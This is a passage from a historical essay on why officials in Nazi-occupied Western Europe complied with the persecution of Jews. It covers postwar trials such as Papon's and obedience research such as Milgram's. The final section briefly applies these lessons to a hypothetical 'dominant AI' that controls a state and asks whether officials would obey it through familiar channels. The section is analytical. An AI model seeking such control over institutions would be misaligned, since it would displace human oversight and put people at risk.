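The argument also requires the official who stays to do less harm than his replacement would. In Bousquet's case, the Germans came to consider him too soft and had Joseph Darnand replace him at the end of 1943. Darnand led the Milice, a French paramilitary force that fought the resistance, and was clearly a more committed collaborator. But Bousquet had already organised the largest roundups in France, and keeping Darnand out had not helped the people whom Bousquet's police arrested.

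Officials who refused a task also did not always lose their posts, and the Brussels mayors did not lose theirs over the star. In September 1943, when Germany took over the Italian occupation zone in south-eastern France, the French authorities refused to join the hunt for Jews. ONAC reports that the Germans then carried it out themselves. They did the same in Nancy after the failed roundup, according to *Sous prefecture*, a local memorial site. German police could therefore take over from the French, but they arrived later and were too few to do so everywhere.

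The Germans could most easily replace officials who were at the top or who refused alone. They needed only one new secretary-general for a Belgian ministry, and in the Netherlands they could replace a few reluctant officers with auxiliary police. Replacing 180 Utrecht policemen at once would have been much harder than replacing fifteen, which may be why Kerlen worked so hard to persuade the others.

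## How did courts judge officials who had obeyed?

After the war, Dutch policemen seldom lost their jobs for having arrested Jews, although colleagues who refused to make the arrests had often lost theirs during the occupation. The courts and purge committees were mainly looking for people who had betrayed their country, which did not obviously include officials who had obeyed their own superiors. Most of the people who could have testified against these officials were also dead.

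### The purges after the war

In January 1944, the Dutch government in London prepared a Purge Ruling that let the authorities suspend, demote or dismiss officials who had collaborated. About 10 per cent of the country's 380,000 civil servants went through the procedure, according to *Failures and mistakes* (de Haan, 2010). But in December 1945, after complaints about excesses, the interior minister reinstated all suspended officials except in the most serious cases.

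Bakker writes that the purge ignored the Aryan declaration, the registration of Jews, ordinary arrests and the transports. Courts did convict policemen who had hunted Jews, but for robbery, extortion or violence. The senior officials' cases followed the same pattern. Karel Frederiks lost his post at the interior ministry for weakening the spirit of resistance. He was discharged honourably, on the grounds that he had been loyal to the queen and had prevented much suffering by staying. Jacob Lentz, whose inspectorate kept the central file of Jews, received three years in prison for helping with the labour draft and with new ration cards designed to starve out the resistance. R.A. Verwey of social affairs lost his post and 30 per cent of his pension for helping to send Dutch workers to Germany. Nobody held him to account for sending nearly 8,000 Jews to labour camps inside the Netherlands.

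Some mayors went unpunished even though their files recorded that they had "arrested three Jews on the request of the SD" or done something similar. De Haan points out that other people received death sentences for helping to deport Jews.

Frederiks defended himself by citing the 1937 Instructions and the 632 Jews he had exempted from deportation. The Germans sent them to Theresienstadt in September 1944, and they survived. De Haan thinks Frederiks accepted the sacrifice of the other Jews to protect the majority. The chairman of the Dutch parliament, L.G. Kortenhorst, supported officials like him. He argued in 1945 that people had a moral duty to obey an occupier's measures insofar as they served the defeated country, a condition that registering Jews could meet only if Jews did not count as part of the country.

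In Belgium, the military prosecutor in Antwerp investigated the arrests of August 1942. In the case of a deputy police commissioner from the suburb of Deurne, he concluded that the man's superiors, the chief commissioner and the public prosecutor, were responsible, but he closed the case without charging them. Van Doorslaer and colleagues report that he gave two reasons: the commissioners had acted under moral pressure, and the case was "particularly delicate" because it called the conduct of the whole prosecutor's office into question. The first reason carries some weight, since the Germans had threatened the commissioners with Breendonk. The second concerns protecting an institution and has no bearing on whether anyone broke the law. Prosecutors dropped the cases against about twenty policemen, and nobody properly investigated the mayor.

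Van Doorslaer and colleagues suspect that a serious inquiry would have led to other awkward subjects, such as the factories that had worked for Germany and police help against the resistance. By the end of 1945, the Belgian state and its military courts had decided that the Belgian authorities were not responsible for the persecution.

The Belgian criminal code was also poorly suited to these cases, because it dealt with individual offenders and identifiable victims, while the persecution had struck thousands of people at once and left few witnesses. Prosecutors therefore relied mostly on an article about political collaboration and treated anti-Jewish acts as support for the enemy's plans. The article allowed them to convict committed collaborators, some of whom received heavy sentences, but it was much less useful against a policeman who disliked the Germans and had followed Belgian orders.

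In Norway and France, help to the resistance could outweigh an official's part in the arrests. Knut Rød, the State Police inspector who had directed the arrests in Oslo, was tried for treason and acquitted twice between 1945 and 1948 (Riksarkivet, *Landssvikarkivet (The WWII Treason Archive), Oslo police, Verdicts, no. 969*). The courts accepted that he had secretly helped the resistance from inside the State Police, and they treated the arrests as something he had to do to keep that position. They were weighing the benefit to the resisters he helped against the harm to the families he sent to the *Donau*.

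René Bousquet's trial ended similarly. In 1949 a French court sentenced him to five years of "national indignity", a loss of civic rights, but lifted the sentence at once because he had helped the Resistance. The historian Robert Paxton noted in The New York Review of Books in 1999 that the deportations came up only incidentally. French courts after the liberation tried officials for treason and regarded Vichy's anti-Jewish measures as German in origin, so Bousquet's bargain with Oberg was easy to mistake for submission to German pressure.

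### How Papon came to trial

Prosecuting an official for the persecution itself required a different charge. France added crimes against humanity to its criminal law in 1964, with no time limit, so that it could go on prosecuting Germans. Murder had a limit of twenty years, so crimes against humanity was the only charge left when Serge Klarsfeld and the families of victims began to pursue Vichy officials in the 1970s.

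Maurice Papon was in his early thirties when he became secretary-general of the Gironde prefecture, in Bordeaux, in the spring of 1942. He was the chief deputy of the regional prefect, Maurice Sabatier, who delegated extensive powers to him. He ranked far below a Dutch or Belgian secretary-general, despite the shared title. The offices under Papon included the prefecture's department for Jewish affairs, which kept a card index of Jews and their addresses.

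In December 1944 a purge committee let Papon stay in the civil service because he had been favourable to the Resistance. He later became head of the Paris police and, in 1978, budget minister. In May 1981 the newspaper Le Canard Enchaîné published documents about his wartime work. Papon asked a panel of former Resistance leaders to judge his conduct. They accepted that he had been in the Resistance from January 1943, but found he should have resigned in July 1942, when the deportations from Bordeaux began.

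It took another sixteen years to bring Papon to court. In 1987 the Court of Cassation, the highest criminal court, threw out four years of investigation because the judge who conducted it lacked jurisdiction. Paxton also blames President François Mitterrand, who had served Vichy before joining the Resistance, for quietly obstructing such cases. Papon was 87 when the trial opened on 8 October 1997. Sabatier and Jean Leguay, Bousquet's delegate, had both died in 1989, and a gunman had killed Bousquet in 1993.

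### The convoys and the documents

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Papon v. France* (2002) sets out the charges against Papon. Ten trains carried 1,560 Jews away from the Bordeaux area between 1942 and 1944, and he faced trial over eight of them and four police raids. The chief prosecutor in Bordeaux wanted to limit the case to the transports of July, August and October 1942 and January 1944, and to leave out the charge of complicity in murder, but the investigating judges added that charge and four more transports.

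At Papon's trial, the prosecution showed the court his letters. In June 1942, he promised the commander of the gendarmerie "complete instructions" for transferring prisoners to Drancy. In January 1944, he wrote to the head of the Jewish affairs department about separating Jews from "Aryans".

Papon had signed arrest orders for very few people, and the police usually carried out arrests without instructions from him. Michel Bergès, a political scientist who had been among the first to draw attention to Papon's signature, testified for the defence and argued that some of the papers might have been file copies rather than orders.

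The episode most damaging to Papon concerned 81 children. The authorities deported their parents in July 1942, and in August they took the children from their foster homes to deport them too. No document showed who had ordered the children's removal, and the strongest evidence against Papon was that taxi firms had billed the prefecture for collecting them.

The prosecution therefore also relied on the nature of Papon's job. It spoke of "office crimes", in which one official's signature led the next official to act, and argued that Papon had worked so closely with the prefect that he shared responsibility for the whole chain. This comes close to convicting someone for holding a post. The argument was stronger for the Jewish affairs department, which he had supervised directly, than for the police.

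### Papon's defence

Papon said he had been a minor official who only held the pen, and that the prefecture could not withstand German pressure. He called resignation "cowardly" and claimed he had stayed to limit the harm.

His evidence for this last claim was weak. He said he had removed 130 Jews from the deportation lists, but these were non-Jewish husbands and wives whom the Germans or Vichy's own Jewish office had taken off. The documents confirmed one attempt to help, in 1943, when he tried to free a representative of the official Jewish council.

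Papon's help to the Resistance was better documented. Roger-Samuel Bloch, a Jewish resister, stated that Papon had given him information about German troops and had sheltered him several times in 1943 and 1944. Papon could have been deported for this, but it began after the three 1942 transports over which the jury eventually convicted him. The investigating judges had already ruled that a man could belong to the Resistance and still assist in crimes against Jews, a combination the Norwegian courts had excused in Rød's case.

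The defence also asked the court to have the jury decide whether anything would have changed in Bordeaux if Papon had resigned. The court refused because the answer had no legal relevance. An accomplice therefore could not excuse himself by arguing that someone else would have done the work.

Both sides called historians. For the prosecution, Paxton, Marc Olivier Baruch, Jean-Pierre Azéma and Philippe Burrin described how Vichy's officials had chosen to cooperate and had acted on their own initiative. For the defence, Henri Amouroux and Bergès described officials as having yielded to force and protected the population by staying in their posts. Papon's lawyer objected that Paxton was not a witness, since he had seen none of the alleged offences. The court let his testimony stand, though the objection had some merit. Historians could help the jurors understand the documents by explaining what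 prefectures generally did, but they could not establish what Papon had done in a particular week.

### What the court required him to have known

The Court of Cassation had settled the legal test in January 1997. To convict Papon, the jury had to find that he had actively assisted the Nazis' crimes and had known they were part of a concerted plan of persecution. It did not have to find that he shared the Nazis' ideology or belonged to one of their organisations. The ruling made it possible to convict an official for routine compliance, which mattered in Papon's case because nobody at the trial seriously portrayed him as an antisemite.

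Papon testified that his assistant had discovered in August 1942 that Jews were being taken out of France from Drancy. There was no evidence that Papon had asked what happened to them next. The investigating judges believed that he had expected the deportees to die, even if he did not know how.

On 2 April 1998, after nineteen hours of deliberation, the nine jurors and three judges answered 768 questions. They convicted Papon of complicity in the unlawful arrest and imprisonment of Jews on four transports and acquitted him over the other four, The Independent reported. They also acquitted him of complicity in murder. In 1995, the chief prosecutor had wanted to limit the case to the same four transports over which Papon was convicted.

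The jurors gave a list of answers without reasons, but the newspaper concluded that they had in effect believed Papon when he said he knew nothing of the death camps. Paxton reads the verdict in much the same way. He adds that Papon could tell from the overcrowded trains, which carried children and others unfit for work, that the deportees faced terrible treatment. On this reading, an official could be guilty of a crime against humanity without knowing about Auschwitz, as long as he knew he was helping to round people up because they were Jews.

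The court sentenced Papon to ten years in prison. The prosecutor had asked for twenty, and lawyers for the families had expected a life sentence, according to JTA's *10 year sentence for Papon evokes relief and bitterness* (1999). Papon fled to Switzerland before his appeal in October 1999, and the Court of Cassation refused to hear it because he had not surrendered to custody. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2002 that the refusal had violated his right of access to a court. The Court of Cassation then examined his appeal and rejected it in June 2004, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Maurice Papon*.

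### Dividing the bill with the state

In July 1995, President Jacques Chirac publicly acknowledged France's collective responsibility for Vichy's misdeeds, which Mitterrand had always refused to do. His statement had no legal force. When Papon asked the state to pay the €719,559 in damages and costs that he owed the victims' families, the interior ministry refused and denied that the state was liable.

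Boissard (2002), the legal adviser who presented the case to the Conseil d'État, explained that the state pays when an official causes harm through a failing of the service, but the official pays if the fault is personal and separable from his duties. Sometimes they share the payment. In a 1951 case, the state had to pay half after a drunken driver crashed an official lorry with badly maintained brakes.

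On 12 April 2002 the Conseil d'État (2002) divided Papon's debt in the same proportion. It found him personally at fault because he had accepted direct authority over the Jewish affairs department, although this did not come with his post. He had also acted on his own initiative, ahead of his superiors' instructions, to make the searches and arrests as fast and effective as possible. Finally, he had tried to make the four convoys as large as he could, including by ensuring that children in foster homes could not be left out. The court held that German pressure alone could not explain his conduct.

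The state was at fault for what the French administration had done independently of Papon and without direct German compulsion. The administration had set up the internment camp at Mérignac, near Bordeaux, created the card index, and ordered police and officials to help with the arrests and convoys. The Conseil d'État held that the state was still liable even though a decree of August 1944 had declared Vichy's anti-Jewish measures void, because voiding them as plainly illegal amounted to an admission that applying them could be wrongful.

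### Can one official answer for a chain?

Papon called himself a scapegoat, with some justification. Officials in some ninety prefectures had handled deportations, and he was the only one of them to stand trial for crimes against humanity. He had outlived his superiors, including Sabatier, who had told the Resistance panel in 1981 that he took full responsibility for the prefecture's anti-Jewish work.

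The historian Michael Marrus drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, saying that thousands of officials should have faced justice. The Bordeaux court told the defence that it was trying a man, not a state or an administration. If he did what the indictment alleged, the failure to try others does not make him innocent.

The long delay was a more serious problem, because a trial about a chain of offices depends on knowing who did what. The defence complained that investigators had seized papers selectively and asked for the complete archives of the regional police intendant, but the court decided that it did not need them. It also noted that witnesses had died on both sides, but this did not make up for the loss of Sabatier, who could have said which decisions he had left to Papon. The acquittals suggest that the jurors did not hold Papon responsible for everything the prefecture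 had done.

Laughland, in *Bad judgement at Bordeaux*, disputed the widespread view that Papon's conviction had strengthened the principles for holding individuals responsible inside bureaucracies. But the case did leave a clear rule on superior orders. Obedience had not been a defence since Nuremberg, and the investigating judges applied this to a civil servant. They ruled that Papon could not excuse himself by citing his superiors, the law, duress, his subordinates or a BBC broadcast of January 1942 in which the Free French had urged officials to stay at their posts.

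It is less clear how courts would have treated a clerk who had only followed orders. He could have met the criminal test, which required active help and knowledge. But the Conseil d'État based Papon's personal fault largely on his initiative, so a clerk who merely obeyed might have been guilty of the same crime and still had the state pay his damages.

Urvoas, Vidalies and other French Socialist members of parliament later cited the Papon case when they proposed adding a sentence to the criminal code. It would have declared any order to commit genocide or a crime against humanity manifestly illegal. Few officials in 1942 received an order that named such a crime. The prefecture's staff were told to update a card index or pay for taxis, and they would have had to work out for themselves what crime this served.

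## Why did officials who were not Nazis comply?

The court in Bordeaux could convict Papon without deciding why he acted as he did. Motives are hard to establish, because a policeman who arrested a family out of ambition filled out the same report as one who acted out of habit or respect for the law. Most of the officials' own explanations come from purge files and trials, where they were defending themselves. A more useful question is what each motive would have led officials to do when circumstances changed, such as when an order had no legal basis or no superior was watching.

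The sociologist Max Weber described all three motives in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Modern officials obey because they believe in the validity of rules (legalism) and because fear of losing their salary and standing ties them to whoever holds power (careerism). They also take pride in carrying out an order they think wrong "exactly as if the order agreed with" their own convictions, once they have objected and their superior has insisted (role obedience).

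Weber thought the state would collapse unless officials carried out orders even when they disagreed with them. But he assumed that a political leader stood above the officials and took personal responsibility for what they did. In the Netherlands and Belgium, the political leaders had left, and the orders now came from an enemy.

### Careerism

A careerist would probably obey most carefully where superiors can check, do little that earns no reward, and change his behavior when he thinks someone else will soon be in charge.

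In *The other side of the Anne Frank story*, the criminologist Frank Bovenkerk (2000) draws on Meershoek's research to describe two Amsterdam police inspectors, out of twenty, who said they would no longer fetch Jews from their homes. Their superiors ordered them to join that night's raid and told them to telephone their wives. Refusal meant certain dismissal, and a permanent government job was hard to find so soon after the Depression. One inspector changed his mind, but the other, Jan van den Oever, still refused, with his wife's support, and lost his post.

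Some officials were ambitious for their institution, as Bousquet was for the French police. Van Setten told NL Times that the general attitude in the Dutch ministries was "let's make the best of it in the interest of the population". Before the war, property rights and freedom of contract had delayed tenant protection, but under the occupation the ministries could simply introduce it. Officials who had wanted such reforms for years had a reason to stay on good terms with their German supervisors.

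Careerism does not explain well why officials did work that brought them no reward. The Belgian clerks who filled out forms for small children had no order to do so, and Bovenkerk thinks Lentz designed his technically perfect identity documents purely out of pride in accurate administration. Secret disobedience, such as the warnings in Nancy, also carried less professional risk than many officials assumed, so more policemen could have done the same if only concern for their careers had held them back.

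The timing fits careerism better. Officials became less cooperative from late 1942, when a German defeat looked more likely and they had to consider who would employ them afterwards. But by then the Germans were also drafting non-Jews for labour, so police who didn't enforce orders may have been worried about their relatives rather than their careers.

### Legalism

Some officials came close to pure legalism, obeying or refusing orders based on their legal form rather than the harm they would do. Snouck Hurgronje wanted the Germans to exclude Jews from public office by ordinance, and Vossen in Belgium threatened to leave over firearm searches that broke Belgian law.

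The political philosopher Hannah Arendt found the same outlook in Adolf Eichmann, whose trial in Israel she described in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963). Eichmann told the court that he had obeyed the law as well as orders, and even that he had tried to live by Kant's moral philosophy. He treated Hitler's will as the law of the land. He had once helped a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple from Vienna, and these exceptions still made him uncomfortable because he believed a law should have none. Arendt saw no hatred behind his work and no real motive except his eagerness for promotion, and she called this the banality of evil.

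Hannah Arendt's portrait of Eichmann as a man who cared only about rules and promotion probably fits many Dutch and Belgian officials better than it fits him. In interviews he gave to a Nazi sympathiser in Argentina in the 1950s, later studied by the philosopher Bettina Stangneth, he regretted that the killing had not been complete. In Hungary, he had tricked the Jewish Council so that he could send off another train after Horthy had ordered a halt. A man like the one Arendt described would have had little reason to do that.

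The stronger objection to legalism as an explanation is that officials applied the law selectively. Police in Norway and Hungary acted before all the relevant laws were in place, and Belgian municipalities stamped identity cards without any ordinance. The Dutch criminal code of 1886 made assisting the enemy a crime, as Bovenkerk points out, and the 1937 Instructions prohibited deportations, yet few officials cited either. Belgian notaries did use the law to refuse cooperation, but only when the Germans wanted to sell houses. Many officials seem to have used the law to justify decisions they had made on other grounds.

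### Role obedience

If officials obeyed because they thought their office required it, they should also have obeyed superiors who told them not to cooperate. There is good evidence that they did. Brussels constables stayed out of a roundup on their superiors' orders, while Antwerp constables carried one out on theirs. Dutch railwaymen drove deportation trains for two years, then went on strike nationwide when their government told them to.

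Officials apparently obeyed superiors only when they were close by. The Dutch government in London was the lawful employer of every Dutch official, but its ban on helping with the persecution, broadcast in October 1943, had no effect.

Raul Hilberg (1961), in *The Destruction of the European Jews*, explained how such obedience could produce a genocide. He divided the process into defining who was a Jew, taking Jews' property, concentrating them in certain places, and killing them. No single agency ran all of this. Finance officials, lawyers and railway planners each did the work they already specialised in, and most never saw a victim. Hilberg also collected the excuses of the Germans involved, who said that they had orders, that they felt no personal hatred, that one man could not have stopped it, and that the real crime was what the next man did.

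Hilberg was writing about German officials, but Dutch ones reasoned much the same way. One Amsterdam inspector said after the war that since the arrests could not be prevented, they had decided to "get it done as smoothly as possible". Others told critics that it was better for Jews to be picked up by familiar Dutch policemen than by brutal German ones.

The division of labour explains the clerks' compliance better than that of the police, who saw the people they arrested. Bystanders in Amsterdam jeered at the police, so the Germans moved the arrests to the night. According to Bovenkerk, the officers spent the afternoon before a raid in a room without a telephone, so that they could not warn friends or acquaintances. This precaution suggests that their superiors were not sure the men would obey.

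The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman took Hilberg's argument further in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), claiming that modern bureaucracy itself makes people morally indifferent. Bovenkerk objects that mass murder has also happened in societies with little bureaucracy. He thinks whom an administration serves and how its leaders behave matter more. He blames the Dutch Supreme Court, the exiled queen and the Amsterdam police chief, Sybren Tulp, for setting a bad example.

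Tulp's career supports him. Meershoek's portrait of the chief, *‘Een aimabele vent, op het eerste gezicht’* (2026), describes a former colonial soldier who belonged to both the NSB and the SS but was popular with his staff. He went out with his men during the raids. In his earlier study of the Amsterdam force, Meershoek gave more weight to a slow centralisation that had begun before the war and had freed the police from the city council's control. A reviewer of that book found this hard to reconcile with how the force's cooperation faltered when Tulp died in October 1942. A centralisation that took years cannot explain such a sudden change. But the timing doesn't prove that Tulp had sustained the cooperation, because the Germans were also bringing in units of Dutch Nazis that autumn.

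### A German police battalion

On 13 July 1942, about 500 German reserve policemen arrived at the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, ordered them to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people, but said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did, and the others shot some 1,500 people that day.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs the conduct of Reserve Police Battalion 101 from the interrogations of 210 of its members in the 1960s. Most were middle-aged men from Hamburg, many of them workers, and nobody had selected them for their zeal. Browning estimates that in one massacre, between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the task. By the end of 1943 the battalion had taken part in killing at least 83,000 Jews, including those it put on trains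 to Treblinka.

Bovenkerk cites Browning's book as evidence of a human need to obey superiors. Browning gave at least as much weight to pressure from comrades. Stepping out meant leaving the unpleasant work to the others and looking weak, and most men could not bring themselves to do it. He also found evidence of careerism. One lieutenant who refused to take part said he had a family business at home and did not need promotion.

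Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations as Browning and came to a very different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they thought it was right, having grown up in a German culture in which people had for generations wanted the Jews eliminated. He refused to rely on statements in which the men excused themselves, and pointed instead to their cruelty and to the photographs they took as souvenirs. Browning replied that the battalion had included fourteen men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in that culture but, according to the thin evidence available, behaved like the rest.

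Goldhagen was right to distrust the testimony, and his point about cruelty counts against the view that the men were only obeying. But his theory is specifically about Germans, so it cannot explain why a policeman in Amsterdam or Paris made arrests.

Browning's case applies to occupied countries in one respect, because it shows that ordinary policemen can do terrible things without being fanatics or being threatened. Most of the men he studied took part in the shootings even though they could opt out, and he knew of no documented case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians.

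The case of Battalion 101 reveals much less about how a Dutch or Belgian official reached his decision. The battalion's men served their own country in wartime, after nine years of Nazi propaganda, and were far from home among people whose language few of them spoke. An Antwerp constable worked for an enemy in his own city and could expect to meet his victims' neighbours again. He also did not have to kill anyone himself, which made it easier to comply and to avoid asking what would happen to the victims.

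### The obedience experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried to isolate obedience from other motives. In a study he published in 1963, forty men from the New Haven area came to a laboratory at Yale for $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened. An experimenter in a grey coat told them to teach word pairs to another man and to give him an electric shock for each mistake. The machine had thirty switches, rising in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, from "please continue" to "you have no other choice, you must go on".

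Twenty-six of the forty men went to 450 volts. Many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously as they did so. Milgram then varied the design, and described the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Variation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
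| Someone else gave the shocks while the participant did another part of the job | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0 of 20 |
| Participant chose the voltage himself | 1 of 40 |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, only about a fifth of participants gave the strongest shock when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Some of the others gave weaker shocks than he had ordered but told him they were following instructions, much like the policemen who falsely reported that nobody was home.

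Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He chose that point because most of Milgram's participants who passed it had continued to the maximum voltage. Of Burger's 40 participants, 28 (70 per cent) were ready to continue, against 33 of 40 in the comparable Milgram experiment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing another person refuse made little difference this time, and 19 of 30 participants were still ready to continue. Burger had screened out people who seemed likely to find the experience too stressful, so his sample may have been somewhat more willing than the general public.

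Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that Milgram's participants were obeying orders at all. Only the last of the four phrases the experimenter used to urge people on was plainly an order, and in Burger's study everyone who heard it refused to continue. Haslam and Reicher think participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed they were helping science, which they call engaged followership. With a colleague, they asked psychologists and students to read descriptions of Milgram's variations and judge how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter. In general, more people had gone to 450 volts in the variations that received higher ratings.

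Most officials in the occupied countries did not identify with the Germans, but many identified strongly with their own force or office. Jahn wanted good population registers, Bousquet wanted a French police that answered to Frenchmen, and Tulp's men liked their chief. Engaged followership can explain their compliance if they were loyal to their own institution and the occupier only had to work through it.

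Some of Milgram's participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed a questionnaire from the time and found that people who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. The obedience rate of 65 per cent may therefore be too high for people who were sure they were hurting someone.

The experiments show that people can do apparent harm without hatred, fear of punishment or hope of promotion, because none of these was present in the laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about years of office work. A participant had less than an hour and nobody to ask. A town clerk in 1941 could think about an order overnight, talk to his wife or pastor, and listen to the BBC, so he had more chances to refuse. But he also had months to get used to what he was doing. The table partly fits the historical pattern, in that clerks, who never touched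 anyone, objected less than policemen did. But that pattern has other possible causes, and no experiment has lasted long enough to tell them apart.

### How small steps bind people

Milgram thought people went on partly because the shocks increased in 15-volt steps. Someone who has just given 195 volts has no obvious reason to refuse to give 210. If he stops, he more or less admits that the earlier shocks were wrong too, whereas by continuing he can keep believing they were justified.

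People also agree more easily to a large request after a small one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Seventeen per cent of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had been asked two weeks before to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

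Dutch officials went through a similar sequence. They first stopped appointing Jews, then declared their own ancestry, then removed Jewish colleagues, who kept their pay, and then registered the whole Jewish population. Each measure used the definitions and lists from the one before. The Supreme Court justices had already filled out their ancestry declarations when the Germans removed Visser, and protesting then would have raised the question of why they had cooperated in October.

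Bovenkerk, adapting a model by the historian Peter Romijn, describes how officials' reasons for staying changed over time. At first they said that someone worse would replace them if they left. As the measures became harsher, this argument lost credibility, and they said they were only obeying orders. In the end they could still claim that they had as much right as anyone to want to survive.

But not everyone who had complied earlier continued to do so. Coelst refused to hand out the stars even though Brussels had compiled the register, and the policemen in Nancy warned people they had registered themselves. Small steps also explain less in Norway, where the mass arrests came only months after officials stamped Jews' papers.

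People who stopped complying often did so when a new step seemed clearly different from the one before. Dominic Packer (2008) compared several of Milgram's experiments and found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner asked to be released. Policemen faced a comparable moment when they had to arrest people who were obviously harmless. According to Meershoek, most Amsterdam officers disliked the arrests, especially once they had to take the old, the sick and the weak.

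### Prejudice, anti-communism and fear

Prejudice could make compliance easier even for officials who were not Nazis. An official who saw Jews as outsiders would feel less obligation to them, and would probably object more when the victims were fellow citizens. This is roughly what happened in Belgium, where the early protests were about Jewish citizens losing their posts, not about the registration of foreigners.

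The Netherlands is the main evidence against this explanation. About 120,000 of its 140,000 Jews were Dutch, and they were largely assimilated, yet town halls registered them without a recorded protest. Officials' personal attitudes also did not reliably predict their conduct. Coelst disliked Jews but refused to hand out the star, and the Norwegian passport official who was notoriously strict with refugees saved their register from the Germans. Presser mentions an NSB member whom the Germans locked up in Westerbork as a friend of the Jews, and who was due to be sent to the gas chambers wearing both his party badge and a star.

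Many officials shared the occupier's aim of fighting communism. This gave police forces a reason to exchange information with the Sipo-SD, and could have made later cooperation against Jews seem normal. In 1941 two Dutch secretaries-general signed a proclamation that called resistance fighters "reckless and criminal elements". Dutch municipal police also gave the Sipo-SD information about communists, though the criminologist Cyrille Fijnaut thinks a full account of the subject requires more research.

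Denmark imprisoned its communists but refused to pass anti-Jewish laws, so cooperation against communists did not have to lead to cooperation against Jews. In Belgium, the gendarmes at Seraing hesitated even to arrest communists. Anti-communism probably helped police leaders get along with the Germans, but it gave constables no reason to arrest families with small children.

Fear of punishment made some officials comply, but it was not the main cause everywhere. Weber counted fear of the powerful among the strongest reasons why people obey, and it clearly mattered in Antwerp in August 1942, when the Germans threatened police commissioners with the Breendonk prison camp. Dutch officials, however, generally complied more when the penalties were lighter. Almost all of them signed the Aryan declaration in 1940, before anyone had gone to a camp for refusing, and more policemen refused orders or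 went into hiding in 1943, when the penalties were harsher.

Officials could not know how mild the punishment for refusing would be. After February 1941 Mauthausen was well known in the Netherlands, so an official may have sincerely feared a punishment that the Germans did not intend to impose.

### What officials knew about the killing

Many officials believed, or later said they had believed, that the Jews were being sent to work camps. A policeman who believed this could have seen an arrest as a harsh kind of labour draft, but the belief would have become harder to hold each time he had to arrest someone who could not work.

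The Germans did little to make the story convincing. On 29 June 1942 the Dutch evening papers quoted Fritz Schmidt, one of Seyss-Inquart's commissioners-general, as saying that the Jews would go back to where they came from as poor as they had arrived. The historian Loe de Jong notes in *Koninkrijk*, his history of the Netherlands in the war, that Schmidt mentioned no exceptions. Van den Oever refused that August because, according to Bakker, he was convinced that the people he was supposed to fetch had reason to fear for their lives. As far as anyone knows, he had no secret information. On 17 October Queen Wilhelmina spoke on the radio from London of the "systematic extermination" of Dutch Jews.

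The historian Bart van der Boom argues that people understood such words differently at the time. He analysed 164 wartime diaries by Jews and non-Jews and summarised the results on Oxford University Press's OUPblog. He found terms such as "extermination" or "destruction" in 67 of the diaries. But two thirds of these diarists also expected the deportees to live in camps and work, and none clearly wrote that the Germans would kill them on arrival.

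Van der Boom's main example is Etty Hillesum, a young Jewish writer in Amsterdam. In July 1942 she wrote that the Germans wanted to destroy the Jews completely and that people could have no more illusions. During those same days she planned which sandals to take, worried about getting toothache in the camp and decided to pack her Russian dictionary. Van der Boom concludes that she understood extermination as exile to a place where many people would die in the long run. In *The Auschwitz reservation* (2017) he adds that Jews and non-Jews alike thought the Germans would not have enough time to carry out their threats. They therefore misjudged how dangerous deportation was compared with the alternatives.

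Van der Boom called the "guilty bystander" a myth. He reasoned that Jews also obeyed, although they cared about their own fate, so ignorance explained everyone's obedience better than indifference did. His argument caused a fierce dispute in the Netherlands, which Morina and Thijs's *Probing the Limits of Categorization* describes as the latest in a series about the conduct of ordinary people. Evelien Gans and Remco Ensel objected to his use of Jews as a "control group", a phrase from the title of their article, which Burzlaff cites.

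The diaries are good evidence of what people meant by "extermination", and they make it unlikely that a typical Dutch constable pictured gas chambers in the summer of 1942, but they are weaker evidence of why he obeyed. Comparing officials with Jews does not work well, because a Jew who ignored a call-up risked Mauthausen and needed somewhere to hide, while a policeman who refused that summer risked his job. Many of the diarists also expected deportees to die of hard labour, and an official who expected the same already had a strong reason not to help.

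Van der Boom has since compared the Netherlands with Denmark and, according to Morina and Thijs, attributes the different outcomes overwhelmingly to what the occupying and local authorities did rather than to the attitudes of bystanders. Whether Dutch authorities knew about the killing is irrelevant to much of what they did. Their clerks had registered nearly all the country's Jews by the end of August 1941, more than three months before the first extermination camp began operating.

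## What does this suggest about institutions under a dominant AI?

Dutch clerks registered the country's Jews on orders that reached them through their own town halls. A dominant AI is a hypothetical AI that effectively controls a state's decisions. Nobody has seen officials work under one, so the occupation can only suggest how they might behave.

Because the occupier's orders came through familiar channels, many officials served it even though they did not share its aims. Officials might serve a dominant AI for the same reason if its orders came through the same channels. This does not imply that an AI will take power, or that officials would be bound to obey one that did.

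### What the inference assumes

The inference needs four things to be true:

- Officials who did not share the occupier's aims carried out its orders.
- They did so largely because the orders came through familiar channels.
- Officials would treat orders that originate with an AI much as they treated orders that originated with the Germans.
- A dominant AI would need human officials.

The Dutch registry clerks, most of the Paris constables and the Norwegian statisticians who opposed the occupation carried out orders without sharing the aims behind them. The evidence that their superiors did the same is much weaker, because Antwerp's leaders, the Vichy government and the Norwegian State Police all had political reasons to cooperate. The inference therefore applies better to clerks and constables than to ministers and police chiefs. An AI would have to gain control of the top of an institution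 in some other way.

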